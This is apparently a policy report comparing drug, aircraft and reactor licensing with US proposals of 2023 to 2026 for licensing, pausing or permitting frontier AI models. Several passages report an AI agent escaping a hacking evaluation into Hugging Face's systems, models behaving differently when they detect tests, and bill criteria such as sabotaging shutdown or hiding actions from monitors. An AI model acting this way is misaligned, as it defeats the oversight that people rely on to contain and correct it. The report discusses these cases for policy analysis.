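A drug company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it tests a drug on people and again before it sells it. To begin human trials, the company files its laboratory and animal results with a plan for the trial, and may start after 30 days unless the FDA objects. Phase 1 tests safety and dosage on 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers. Phase 2 tests whether the drug seems to work in up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in up to several thousand patients. The company then applies to sell the drug, which it cannot do until the FDA explicitly approves. The whole path commonly takes ten years or more, including about one year for the final review.

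Until 1962, a company only had to show that a drug was safe, and its application took effect automatically if the FDA did not object in time. Congress then required "substantial evidence" from well-controlled trials that the drug worked, ended automatic approval, and put the trials under FDA supervision.

The economist Sam Peltzman estimated the effect in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with a new active ingredient each year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman used data from the years before it to model how the number of new drugs depended on the size of the market for medicines. The model predicted that new drugs would keep arriving at about the old rate, so he attributed essentially the whole fall to the law. He also found that the benefit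 of keeping useless drugs off the market was far too small to make up for the loss.

Peltzman's critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had already been falling since the late 1950s. A model built on a dozen or so yearly figures can't separate the law's effect from the effects of other changes around 1962, such as companies and doctors everywhere becoming more careful after the sedative thalidomide caused birth defects. A simple count also gives a minor variant the same weight as a breakthrough, and FDA officials maintained that the number of important new drugs had hardly changed.

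A comparison with Britain avoids some of these problems, because in the 1960s Britain did not require proof that a drug worked. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States over the decade and about threefold in Britain. If the British figure shows what would have happened in the United States anyway, the American rules roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug, while factors common to both countries roughly tripled it.

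The FDA later became much faster at reviewing drugs. By the late 1980s companies waited more than two years for a decision, largely because the agency had too few reviewers. In 1992 Congress let it charge companies fees to hire more staff, in return for meeting deadlines, which are now ten months for a standard review and six for a priority one. The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times* (2002). The deadlines may have harmed safety. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although the FDA disputed the data.

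Halving the FDA's review time did not lastingly increase the number of new drugs. The FDA approved 53 new active ingredients in 1996, as it worked through its backlog, and 17 in 2002. This follows from the earlier arithmetic, because a drug company keeps developing its next drug while the FDA reviews the last one. The cost of trials affects the rate of discovery, because money spent proving that one drug works can't be spent finding another. If the efficacy rule slowed the industry, it did so mainly through the cost of trials.

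### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate, then approves the factory that makes it, and finally approves each aircraft built there. To get a type certificate, the manufacturer must show that its design meets a long list of written standards. One of them requires any failure that would destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which engineers take to mean less than one chance in a billion per hour of flight.

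Certifying a new aircraft type takes roughly five to nine years, but most of this overlaps with development that would have taken years anyway, because the manufacturer can build and fly prototypes in the meantime. The aircraft must meet the standards in force on the day of the application, and for an airliner these normally stay fixed for five years, a protection that reactor builders in the 1970s did not have.

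The FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything, and it has long let manufacturers' employees do some of the checking on its behalf. Boeing has a unit for this and pays its members. When Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in 2012, the FAA at first gave the unit 28 of the 87 certification plans. By November 2016 the unit had 79 of 91, according to a 2020 report by the Department of Transportation's inspector general.

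The Boeing 737 MAX had new software that could push its nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and the FAA's own engineers never got full information about the change. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Two crashes in the next two years killed 346 people, and the FAA then grounded the MAX for 20 months. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over the people who check aircraft on its behalf.

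There isn't much evidence that certification has slowed the arrival of new airliners. Boeing and Airbus each bring out an entirely new airliner about once a decade, but developing one costs more than $10 billion, which would be enough to explain the pace. Certification has had a clearer influence on what they build. Certifying a change to an approved design takes less proof than certifying a new one, so manufacturers stretch old aircraft and fit new engines to them. Boeing certified the 737 MAX as a change to a design that the FAA first approved in 1967. An AI licence with an easier path for modified models would give developers the same reason to describe each new model as an update.

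### Features that slow an industry

A standard is expensive to meet when it doesn't define how much is enough. An aircraft designer who has shown that a failure will occur less than once in a billion hours can stop working on it. A reactor designer who has to keep radiation exposure as low as "reasonably achievable" can never be sure of having done enough. This is why Trump's order tells the NRC to reconsider that standard and look at fixed limits instead. The drug rule is somewhere in between. It requires "substantial evidence", which is vague, but a company can agree on a trial's design with the FDA beforehand and then run the trial to get a result.

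All three systems put the burden of proof on the applicant, but that burden is much heavier when the applicant can't proceed without the regulator's approval. Before 1962, drugs went through by default if an overworked FDA didn't act in time, as plans for human trials still do. New drugs have since had to wait for FDA approval, so an overworked agency delays them. Applicants also have to answer the regulator's questions, which can take longer than the review itself. The NRC planned to finish an expedited review of a uranium enrichment plant for the French company Orano by April 2027, but moved the date to June because Orano had answered only about half of its questions by October, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Pushes Orano Project Ike Review to June 2027* (2026). Orano says the delay won't affect its plan to start enriching uranium in 2031.

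A regulatory delay slows a project most when no other work can proceed during it. Until this year, a contested NRC hearing had to wait for the staff to finish their technical review, and often took years. Under a new rule, hearings will begin as soon as the NRC accepts that there is an issue to dispute, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). Hearings on new reactor designs should then take at most 18 months and run alongside the review. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) calls these the largest changes to the NRC's procedures since 2004. TerraPower had already overlapped stages by starting work on the non-nuclear parts of its plant a month after the review began.

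Congress may go further. In November the House passed a bill that would let companies start building enrichment plants at their own risk before they have a final licence. Supporters estimate that this could save more than a year without removing any safety or environmental requirement (Keith 2026, *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures*). If they are right, the order of the steps alone has been adding more than a year. The Covid-19 vaccines of 2020 are further evidence that changing the order saves time. Their makers ran trial phases partly in parallel and manufactured doses before they had permission to use them, and they went from the virus's genetic sequence to an authorised vaccine in eleven months.

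Licensing systems tend to run short of reviewers, and the three agencies have responded differently. The FDA charged the industry fees and hired more reviewers, while the FAA delegated review work to manufacturers. The NRC is trying to do more work with fewer people. It has been losing staff unusually fast, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more positions. One of its commissioners told Congress in May that those who left were "the very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

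The NRC is responding in part by reducing how much it has to review. An October rule lets applicants rely on evidence from reactors that the military or the Department of Energy has already authorised. Another rule would limit the NRC's committee of outside experts to legally required reviews and safety issues that are "novel or noteworthy" (The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026)). The NRC says its safety standards are unchanged. Critics including the Union of Concerned Scientists doubt that its reviews will stay as independent. The Boeing 737 MAX is a reason to take their doubts seriously, since the FAA's written standards hadn't changed in that case either.

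### How a licence would fit frontier AI

The country has only five to ten frontier developers, but licensing each model would produce a great many applications. If every developer finished a training run as often as Anthropic, which does so every month or two, an agency would receive 30 to 120 applications a year. The FDA approves about 50 new drugs a year and needs thousands of staff to do it. Most of the people able to judge a frontier model work for the companies that build them, so an AI agency would be tempted to delegate the checking, as the FAA did.

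Because AI development cycles are short, any wait would slow AI development far more than it slows reactor development. The next table applies the earlier formula to review times from the older licensing systems, assuming that the developer is not allowed to start its next model until the review ends.

| Length of review | Fall in pace, six-month cycle | Fall in pace, two-month cycle |
|---|---|---|
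| 6 months (FDA, priority drug) | 50% | 75% |
| 10 months (FDA, standard drug) | 63% | 83% |
| 14 months (NRC, Clinch River) | 70% | 88% |
| 18 months (NRC, limit in the 2025 order) | 75% | 90% |

As in the earlier example, the percentages are upper limits. Still, a review that takes up a seventh of a reactor project's schedule could take up most of an AI project's. Mark and Scher warn that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. That delay is a defect for anyone who only wants safer models, but it would account for most of the slowdown that others want from licensing. The slowdown would be fragile, because Congress has responded to slow reviews of drugs and reactors by demanding faster ones.

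An AI regulator would also lack a good measure of safety. Reactor engineers can estimate how often a core would melt, and drug trials can measure how many patients recover. A developer can test a model for particular dangerous abilities, but a clean result may only mean that the tests were poor or that the model behaved differently because it detected them. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a model's abilities are hardest to establish during training and may not be settled until training ends. They also worry that rules triggered by dangerous properties would discourage developers from looking for those properties.

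The same licensing law could turn out much stricter or much weaker than its drafters intended, because nobody can yet prove that a frontier model is safe. A regulator that took the burden of proof literally might never approve anything. One that wanted to approve models would probably accept the tests that developers already run, and the licence would then delay them by little more than the time needed to complete the paperwork.

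AI also differs in when the danger begins. A pill in a warehouse or a reactor without fuel harms nobody, but a frontier model can do damage before anyone buys it, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment. AI licensing is therefore better compared to the FDA's control over human trials or the NRC's over loading fuel, both of which apply before the dangerous step. Mark and Scher accordingly want approval to cover training as well as release, with a safety case required before development begins. If an agency copied the FDA's rule for trials, which lets a trial start after 30 days unless the FDA objects, it would see every model early and could object to a few, but it would rarely delay a developer by more than a month.

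Licensing also has limited reach over companies abroad. The NRC has no authority over reactors in China, which has built more than fifty since the 1990s. The FDA has more influence on foreign companies because they want to sell in the United States, but an AI developer that didn't need American customers could keep training models without an American licence.

### The proposals of 2023

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee that a new agency should license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and have the power to revoke the licence. Under his proposal, the agency would set safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself or escape, and independent experts would check that companies met them. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, also favoured a new agency. Christina Montgomery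 of IBM preferred to regulate particular uses of AI through existing agencies.

In September of that year the subcommittee's Democratic and Republican leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a one-page framework for a law. Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would have to register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, they would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. The oversight body could audit the companies.

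Both proposals licensed the developer's activity, so in principle they could have covered training. Neither specified how long a review would take, what would justify a refusal or whether a company could train its next model while it waited. The history of the older systems suggests that those details would have determined nearly all of the effect on pace. The conditions the senators listed resemble what California and the EU later required without a licence, and most frontier developers already did some version of them.

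The usual objection was that a licence would protect OpenAI from competitors. Altman said that the rules should spare smaller companies and open-source projects, but a fixed compliance cost is easier for a large company to bear than for a new one. It's unclear whether having fewer competitors would slow frontier progress. The remaining companies might feel less pressure to rush, or they might divide the same chips and investment among themselves and advance just as fast.

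Congress never passed a licensing law, and Altman changed his mind. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous for America's lead.

### Licensing the company or the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan think the FDA is the wrong model for AI. Drug development is slow and doesn't change much from year to year, and a finished pill seldom becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later. A failure in a bank's procedures, by contrast, can make a safe financial product risky overnight. American law therefore mostly regulates drugs individually, while in finance it mostly regulates the firm as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that frontier AI is more like finance, since the risk depends on how a developer guards its secrets, vets its staff and uses its models internally, as well as on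 the models themselves.

Their sample law would cover any company that spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. This includes start-ups with no revenue, which California's test does not cover. Officials would also not have to decide what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust existing models, combine them and connect them to other software, so requiring a licence for each new model would lead to repeated disputes over which changes needed one.

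A company could try to avoid the law by spreading its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and banking regulators have long experience with this trick, and that it would be obvious in an industry with so few firms. They admit they have a weaker answer to dangerous abilities spreading to companies well behind the frontier. That gap is serious for safety but matters less for the pace of progress, which those companies don't set.

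The proposal specifies whom the law should cover but not what it should require, which could range from simple disclosure to the kind of oversight nuclear plants receive, with operating licences and constant inspection. Whom the law covers would still affect how a licence slows progress. A licence for each model would add a wait to every development cycle, whereas a licence for the company would add one wait at the start and then slow the company only through the licence's conditions or the threat of revocation. Those conditions could cover things that a model licence can't easily reach, such as a developer's total use of compute or the use of its models in its own research.

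Bank regulators can limit a bank's growth without closing it. In February 2018, after Wells Fargo's staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' consent, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its controls. The bank stayed open, but the Federal Reserve did not lift the limit until June 2025. An AI regulator could similarly freeze a developer's total compute until the developer fixed a safety problem, while letting it continue to serve customers. The AI regulator's task would be harder, because the Federal Reserve could read the bank's size off its balance sheet and knew what good controls looked like.

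## Federal powers to block or stop a model in the United States

Congress has not passed a licensing law, but in the summer of 2026 the Trump administration held back models from two companies, using export controls on one company and a request to the other. Members of Congress have since been negotiating over whether the law should include a power to stop a model and who should hold it.

### The holds of June and July 2026

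In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary process for the government to review the most capable models before release. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, notes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

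On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model, and the public lost access to both. Anthropic says that Commerce lifted the controls 18 days later, on 30 June, and that access returned the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

OpenAI's hold was shorter and involved no legal order. On 26 June the company released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch until the government asked for a limited one. On 8 July, 12 days later, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

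Export controls are meant to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign buyers. Sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. This may be why Americans lost access too, since an online service can't easily check its users' nationality. The main statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts Commerce's decisions from most of the court review that other agencies face, and it sets no standard for how safe an AI model must be. The request to OpenAI needed no legal basis because the company agreed to it.

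There is no public sign that either hold slowed training. One of the unreleased models that METR later found at Anthropic finished training in July, so it was probably being trained during the hold. The financial loss was also limited. Even if Anthropic had sold nothing for all nineteen days, it would have lost about 5 percent of its annual revenue, and the controls covered only two of its models. This evidence is indirect and does not rule out a delay of a week or two in some internal project.

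### A licence without a statute

The Center for American Progress argues that the administration has created "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime" without authority from Congress. Officials decide what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. The think tank believes OpenAI agreed to the government's request because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The administration reportedly finished the framework for its voluntary reviews in early August but declined to publish it, so outsiders can't tell whether officials treat rival companies alike. The think tank warns that a president could hold back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which his family had invested. It also notes that the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over its attempt to label the company a supply-chain risk.

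The administration maintains that the framework is voluntary, and the order's wording gives this some support. The disclaimer covers only what the order itself authorises, so Commerce could use its older export powers without contradicting it. OpenAI also described its limited preview as a response to a request. But Anthropic had no choice about the export controls, so it is hard to know how free OpenAI later felt to refuse. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

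Federal intervention in 2026 was closer to release approval than to licensing. Officials made decisions about particular models, and neither company needed permission to keep training. A 12-day wait before each release would not change the pace of development, because companies could work on their next models during the review.

### Testing before release

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the senators who proposed licensing in 2023, introduced a narrower bill, S. 2938, in September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who builds, owns or substantially modifies such a model would have to take part and hand over its code, training data and weights on request. The duty would begin once a developer took steps to start the training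 run, but the bill would bar non-participants only from releasing the model. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

Under the bill, the department would test how likely a model is to escape control or help an adversary build weapons, then give the developer a report and recommend ways to contain the risks. The bill sets no standard that a model must pass, so a developer that received an alarming report could still release the model.

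The bill also sets no deadline for the tests, so the length of any delay depends on what counts as taking part. If handing over the model is enough, the delay would be negligible. If the developer has to wait until the tests are complete, a slow department could hold up a release for months, and the bill contains no appeal procedure. In either case, the developer could keep using the model internally.

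S. 2938 might have more effect through any laws that followed it. Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend to Congress a permanent oversight system, including licensing requirements and proposals for monitoring AI hardware. The programme would also have to develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

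### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, in July 2026. Much of the bill resembles the state transparency laws, but the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, whereas the states leave these requirements to the developers. The largest developers would also need assessments from outside organisations licensed by Commerce.

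Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would apply to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, whatever their revenue.

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's, with the same thresholds of 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion of property damage. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so the risk has to be imminent, but the harm could be years away. Read literally, this would cover any model that already poses a foreseeable and material risk of catastrophe. A court might well read it more narrowly, since the section is about emergencies.

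The procedure has two stages. The Secretary can first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger is too urgent. It then has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold one and decide. The provisional order lapses after at most 45 days. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings. The final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, with new findings for each renewal. The restriction can therefore last up to 135 days without a renewal.

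Courts can hear only constitutional claims against a provisional order until a final order replaces it. The federal district court in Washington can then set the final order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but the order stays in force during the lawsuit unless the court suspends it. An 18-day hold like the one on Anthropic could end before any judge examined the evidence. Congress would get a copy of the order within three days.

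Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also applies to modified versions of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs or weights. A developer therefore couldn't escape the order by fine-tuning the model and renaming it, or by using it to train a successor. But an order doesn't have to stop all work. The Secretary could, for example, forbid only hacking tests on machines connected to the internet.

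Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring ten years in prison. At the $40 billion a year used earlier, OpenAI earns about $110 million a day, so the prison term is probably the stronger deterrent.

Section 8 would also become the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue over any other attempt to do so. Officials could not cite such a risk to repeat the June hold, but they could probably still use export controls if their stated concern was that a foreign government might obtain the model.

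The bill as introduced would also bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The part on audits covers any catastrophic-risk rule that requires developers to get approval before training or releasing a model. A state therefore could not adopt its own safety licence or training permit, although the bill creates neither at the federal level.

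### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security would require companies to maintain the ability to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut it down. A company that hosts its own model can already do most of this, so maintaining the ability should cost little. Companies would also have to report incidents within 15 days.

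The department could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, allows action based on a prediction.

The list of qualifying incidents is much broader, however. One kind is unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage. The others require no damage, such as a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding an action from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. Models fairly often pursue unintended goals in minor ways. The main limit on the department would be that its order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

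An order has no expiry date. The company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department has five days to answer. If it doesn't answer, the request is denied. The company can also appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The penalty for defying an order is up to $20 million a day, or about 18 percent of what OpenAI earns in a day.

The order power is directed at models in use. The bill lists stopping inference (the running of a finished model), cutting off access and shutting the system down. The list isn't exhaustive, so the department might claim the power to stop a training run, but it would have a weaker legal basis than the Secretary of Commerce has under section 8.

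Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argues in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that government is unlikely to be able to use such a power quickly enough to stop an intrusion. He also expects companies to treat the legal requirement as a target and stop competing on safety. The speed objection is reasonable, since an order can only follow a determination that an incident has occurred. His claim that the bill would slow innovation is less convincing. He compares AI to commercial drones, which needed years of approvals, but H.R. 9917 requires no approval before a company trains or releases anything.

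### The Senate draft and Anthropic's alternative

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar spent the late summer negotiating a third approach. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises the terms, which Reuters obtained from Senate aides and others close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

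The negotiators had published no text and had not settled how much power the government would hold or who would run the tests. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that they were considering letting the Secretary of Commerce demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions. If the Secretary could demand this proof before release and block any model whose developer did not provide it, the draft would in effect require developers to get government approval before releasing a model.

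In October Anthropic began circulating a bill of its own, with the same 50-person and $1 billion thresholds as the FRONTIER Act. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, and that no other part of the government could act independently. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this, having lost access to its customers in June without a hearing. AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Requiring a judge's approval would make political favouritism harder, but it would also make it harder to get an order quickly, especially when the evidence is technical and the company knows far more than the government.

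The table compares the three published bills with the Senate draft.

| | S. 2938 | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Release without taking part in federal testing | Present or impending catastrophic risk | An incident outside structured testing | A model judged unsafe |
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Models that cost over $100 million in compute, from companies earning at least $500 million from them | Models with the most advanced capabilities |
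| What officials can stop | Release | Development, release or internal use | Mainly the running of a model and access to it | Release |
| Duration | Until the developer takes part | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | No limit stated | Not public |
| Maximum penalty | None stated, minimum $1 million a day | $10 million a day, or ten years in prison | $20 million a day | Not public |
| Review | No special procedure | Hearing, then district court | Reconsideration, then appeals court | Federal court |

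### The Hugging Face incident under each bill

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agent had escaped from an internal evaluation that prompts models to "pursue advanced exploitation", meaning to find and use weaknesses in computer systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the model as unreleased. But a statement announcing the Lieu-Moran bill named GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'*. Both may be right, since OpenAI mentioned several models.

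S. 2938 would not have stopped the test, because its ban on release doesn't apply to a model still in the developer's custody. If the model was above the threshold, OpenAI would have had to take part in the federal programme, and the Department of Energy might have discovered its hacking ability first. The department could then have recommended better containment, but OpenAI could have ignored the advice. As far as its terms are known, the Senate draft has the same gap, because blocking a model's release doesn't stop the developer from testing it. The draft's duty of care might have covered OpenAI's precautions, depending on the final wording.

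The AI Kill Switch Act probably would not have applied to the incident either, although its sponsors cited the incident when they introduced the bill. A covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and this one began during a test. The government could argue that the test ended when the agent left the test environment, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that the bill sets no such limit on "other structured testing".

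The revenue requirement could also be a problem, because a company is covered if it earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year, and that phrase is ambiguous. If it means the particular model, no model would be covered in the year of its release, and an unreleased model would never be covered. If it means all the company's large models together, OpenAI would easily qualify. The department could settle this when it updates the definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days and every year after that.

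The bill may fit poorly because its sponsors seem to have written most of it with other incidents in mind. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. That date also weakens Reason's complaint that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction. The sponsors also cited the Mythos and Fable case, but Commerce acted there because of what the models could do, and a dangerous ability isn't a covered incident under the bill.

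Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act fits best, because it covers development and internal use and makes no exception for tests. The Secretary would have had to find a present or impending risk of a catastrophe on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The break-in caused no known deaths or injuries. But an agent that could get out of its test environment and into another company's systems might do far more damage next time, and that risk would probably have been enough for a provisional order. OpenAI could have answered that it had closed the gap and the risk had passed. If that was true, the Secretary would have had to lift the order, so the likely result would have been a few weeks of restricted testing.

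### Why an emergency power rarely changes the usual pace

An emergency order applies to a named model after officials have found something wrong with it. A developer never has to wait if officials find no problem with its training run. A developer under an order can usually move its chips and researchers to another project, and its rivals carry on as before.

Suppose the leading developer's index score rises by 14 points a year and the Secretary halts all its work on new models for the full 135 days. The developer loses about 5 points of progress, then resumes gaining 14 points a year. If a rival is two months behind, the frontier stops advancing for at most two months before the rival takes the lead.

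Repeated orders would have a larger effect. If a 135-day order delayed one in ten of a developer's six-month cycles, the average cycle would last about 6.45 months and the developer's pace would fall by 7 percent. Even this high rate of emergencies would slow the developer much less than the sequential three-month review in the earlier example.

The FRONTIER Act has one route to a larger slowdown. The Secretary could find that every model above some level of hacking ability presented a catastrophic risk, order all the leading developers to stop, and renew the orders every 90 days. The clause on models trained from a restricted one would hold back many of their successors. One official could in effect cap capability this way. The loose definition of "imminent" makes this possible on paper, but the Secretary would need new findings for every renewal and would have to defend the orders in court.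 A later Secretary could end the policy by letting the orders lapse.

The threat of an order might also slow developers that never receive one. A company that wanted to avoid a sudden halt might test more before each step or keep its riskiest agents off the internet. It might instead search less thoroughly for dangerous abilities, as Ball and Ramakrishnan fear. There is no experience yet to show which effect would be larger.

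### The bills in December 2026

None of these proposals had become law by the start of December 2026. Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January will have to be introduced again.

S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee when Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it. The AI Kill Switch Act is in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants a vote before the session ends. He will have a better chance of getting one from January, when he joins the leadership of the new Democratic majority.

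The Senate talks went from near success to a standstill in under three weeks. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. By 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar were saying that no committee would act before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). In November, Cruz hoped for agreement on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

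Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not signed on to the changes, according to Politico reporting cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Trahan published an outline on 19 November, but a week later Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill's text was not yet out.

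## Permits before large training runs

A training permit applies earlier than an emergency order, before the developer has used the compute or has a model for staff to use internally.

The most detailed American draft is the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, model legislation that members of Congress can borrow from. In April 2024, the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) announced the draft, which has provisions on permits, hardware monitoring, liability and emergency powers. The draft had no congressional sponsor at the time, according to a Politico Pro report quoted in *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024).

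### The 2024 model bill

The bill would create the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration and sort AI systems into four tiers. The table is based on the blogger Zvi's section-by-section reading of the bill in *RTFB*.

| Tier | Initial test | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | Final training run below 10^24 operations | None |
| Medium concern | At least 10^24 operations, and no higher tier applies | Register the training plan, test monthly, and stop and report at 80 percent on any listed benchmark |
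| High concern | A capability that could pose major security risks, or capabilities at or near the frontier | Obtain permits |
| Extremely high concern | The agency defines it within 12 months | The agency sets deployment rules within 30 months |

Every frontier model is a high-concern system by definition. Its developer would need separate permits for the hardware, training, possession of the weights and deployment. A training permit would cover one system, and the developer would need another permit to add a feature that the application didn't mention.

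The agency would score each application. For training, it would consider the maximum capabilities the developer intends, why they are safe, and whether the developer has a theory that predicts how they will emerge. The developer would also need a compute budget, a schedule, protection against the model escaping, and a plan for what to do if the forecast turns out wrong, including a full halt. The score would include the applicant's reputation and its record of forecasting capabilities. The bill lets the agency decide what score is enough, and Zvi worries that officials could use this discretion to favour some companies.

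A panel of three randomly chosen officials would decide within 60 days, with help from private technical evaluators. It could approve, refuse, attach conditions or ask for revisions. A developer could appeal a refusal to a board, which may consider the case afresh, and then to a court. Training after a refusal would be a felony punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison. Using or improving a frontier model without a permit would be a misdemeanour punishable by six months to a year in prison. As Zvi points out, this makes it safer to never apply than to apply, be refused and train anyway.

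The Center for AI Policy published a narrower successor bill in April 2025. It exempts developers that spend less than $1 billion on training and requires the rest to get an independent audit and then a permit before deployment (Center for AI Policy, 2025). The announcement doesn't mention a training permit. If the bill has none, a developer could train a model and use it for its own research without permission. *Model Legislation* (Center for AI Policy, 2025) still describes this version as "relatively ambitious" compared with what Congress was discussing.

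### From notice to approval

Belfield proposes a path from notice to risk assessment to approval. The approval would resemble the permission that regulators already require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Developers would have an incentive to accept oversight because only those that did could accumulate enough advanced chips for a frontier run. He expects the risk assessment to add little work because companies already plan such runs carefully. That seems right for the paperwork, but companies would also have to wait for a regulator's approval.

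President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 took the first step towards permits by telling developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, along with their security measures and safety test results. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation requiring regular reports. The Center for AI Policy says in its *Model Legislation* (2024) that it supported the regulation and urged Congress to authorise it explicitly. Congress didn't, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

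Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that the largest projects need approval before large-scale training and again before deployment, with monitoring after release. This is simpler than requiring four permits. The first approval would affect the pace of progress more, because a developer can work on its next model while it waits for the second.

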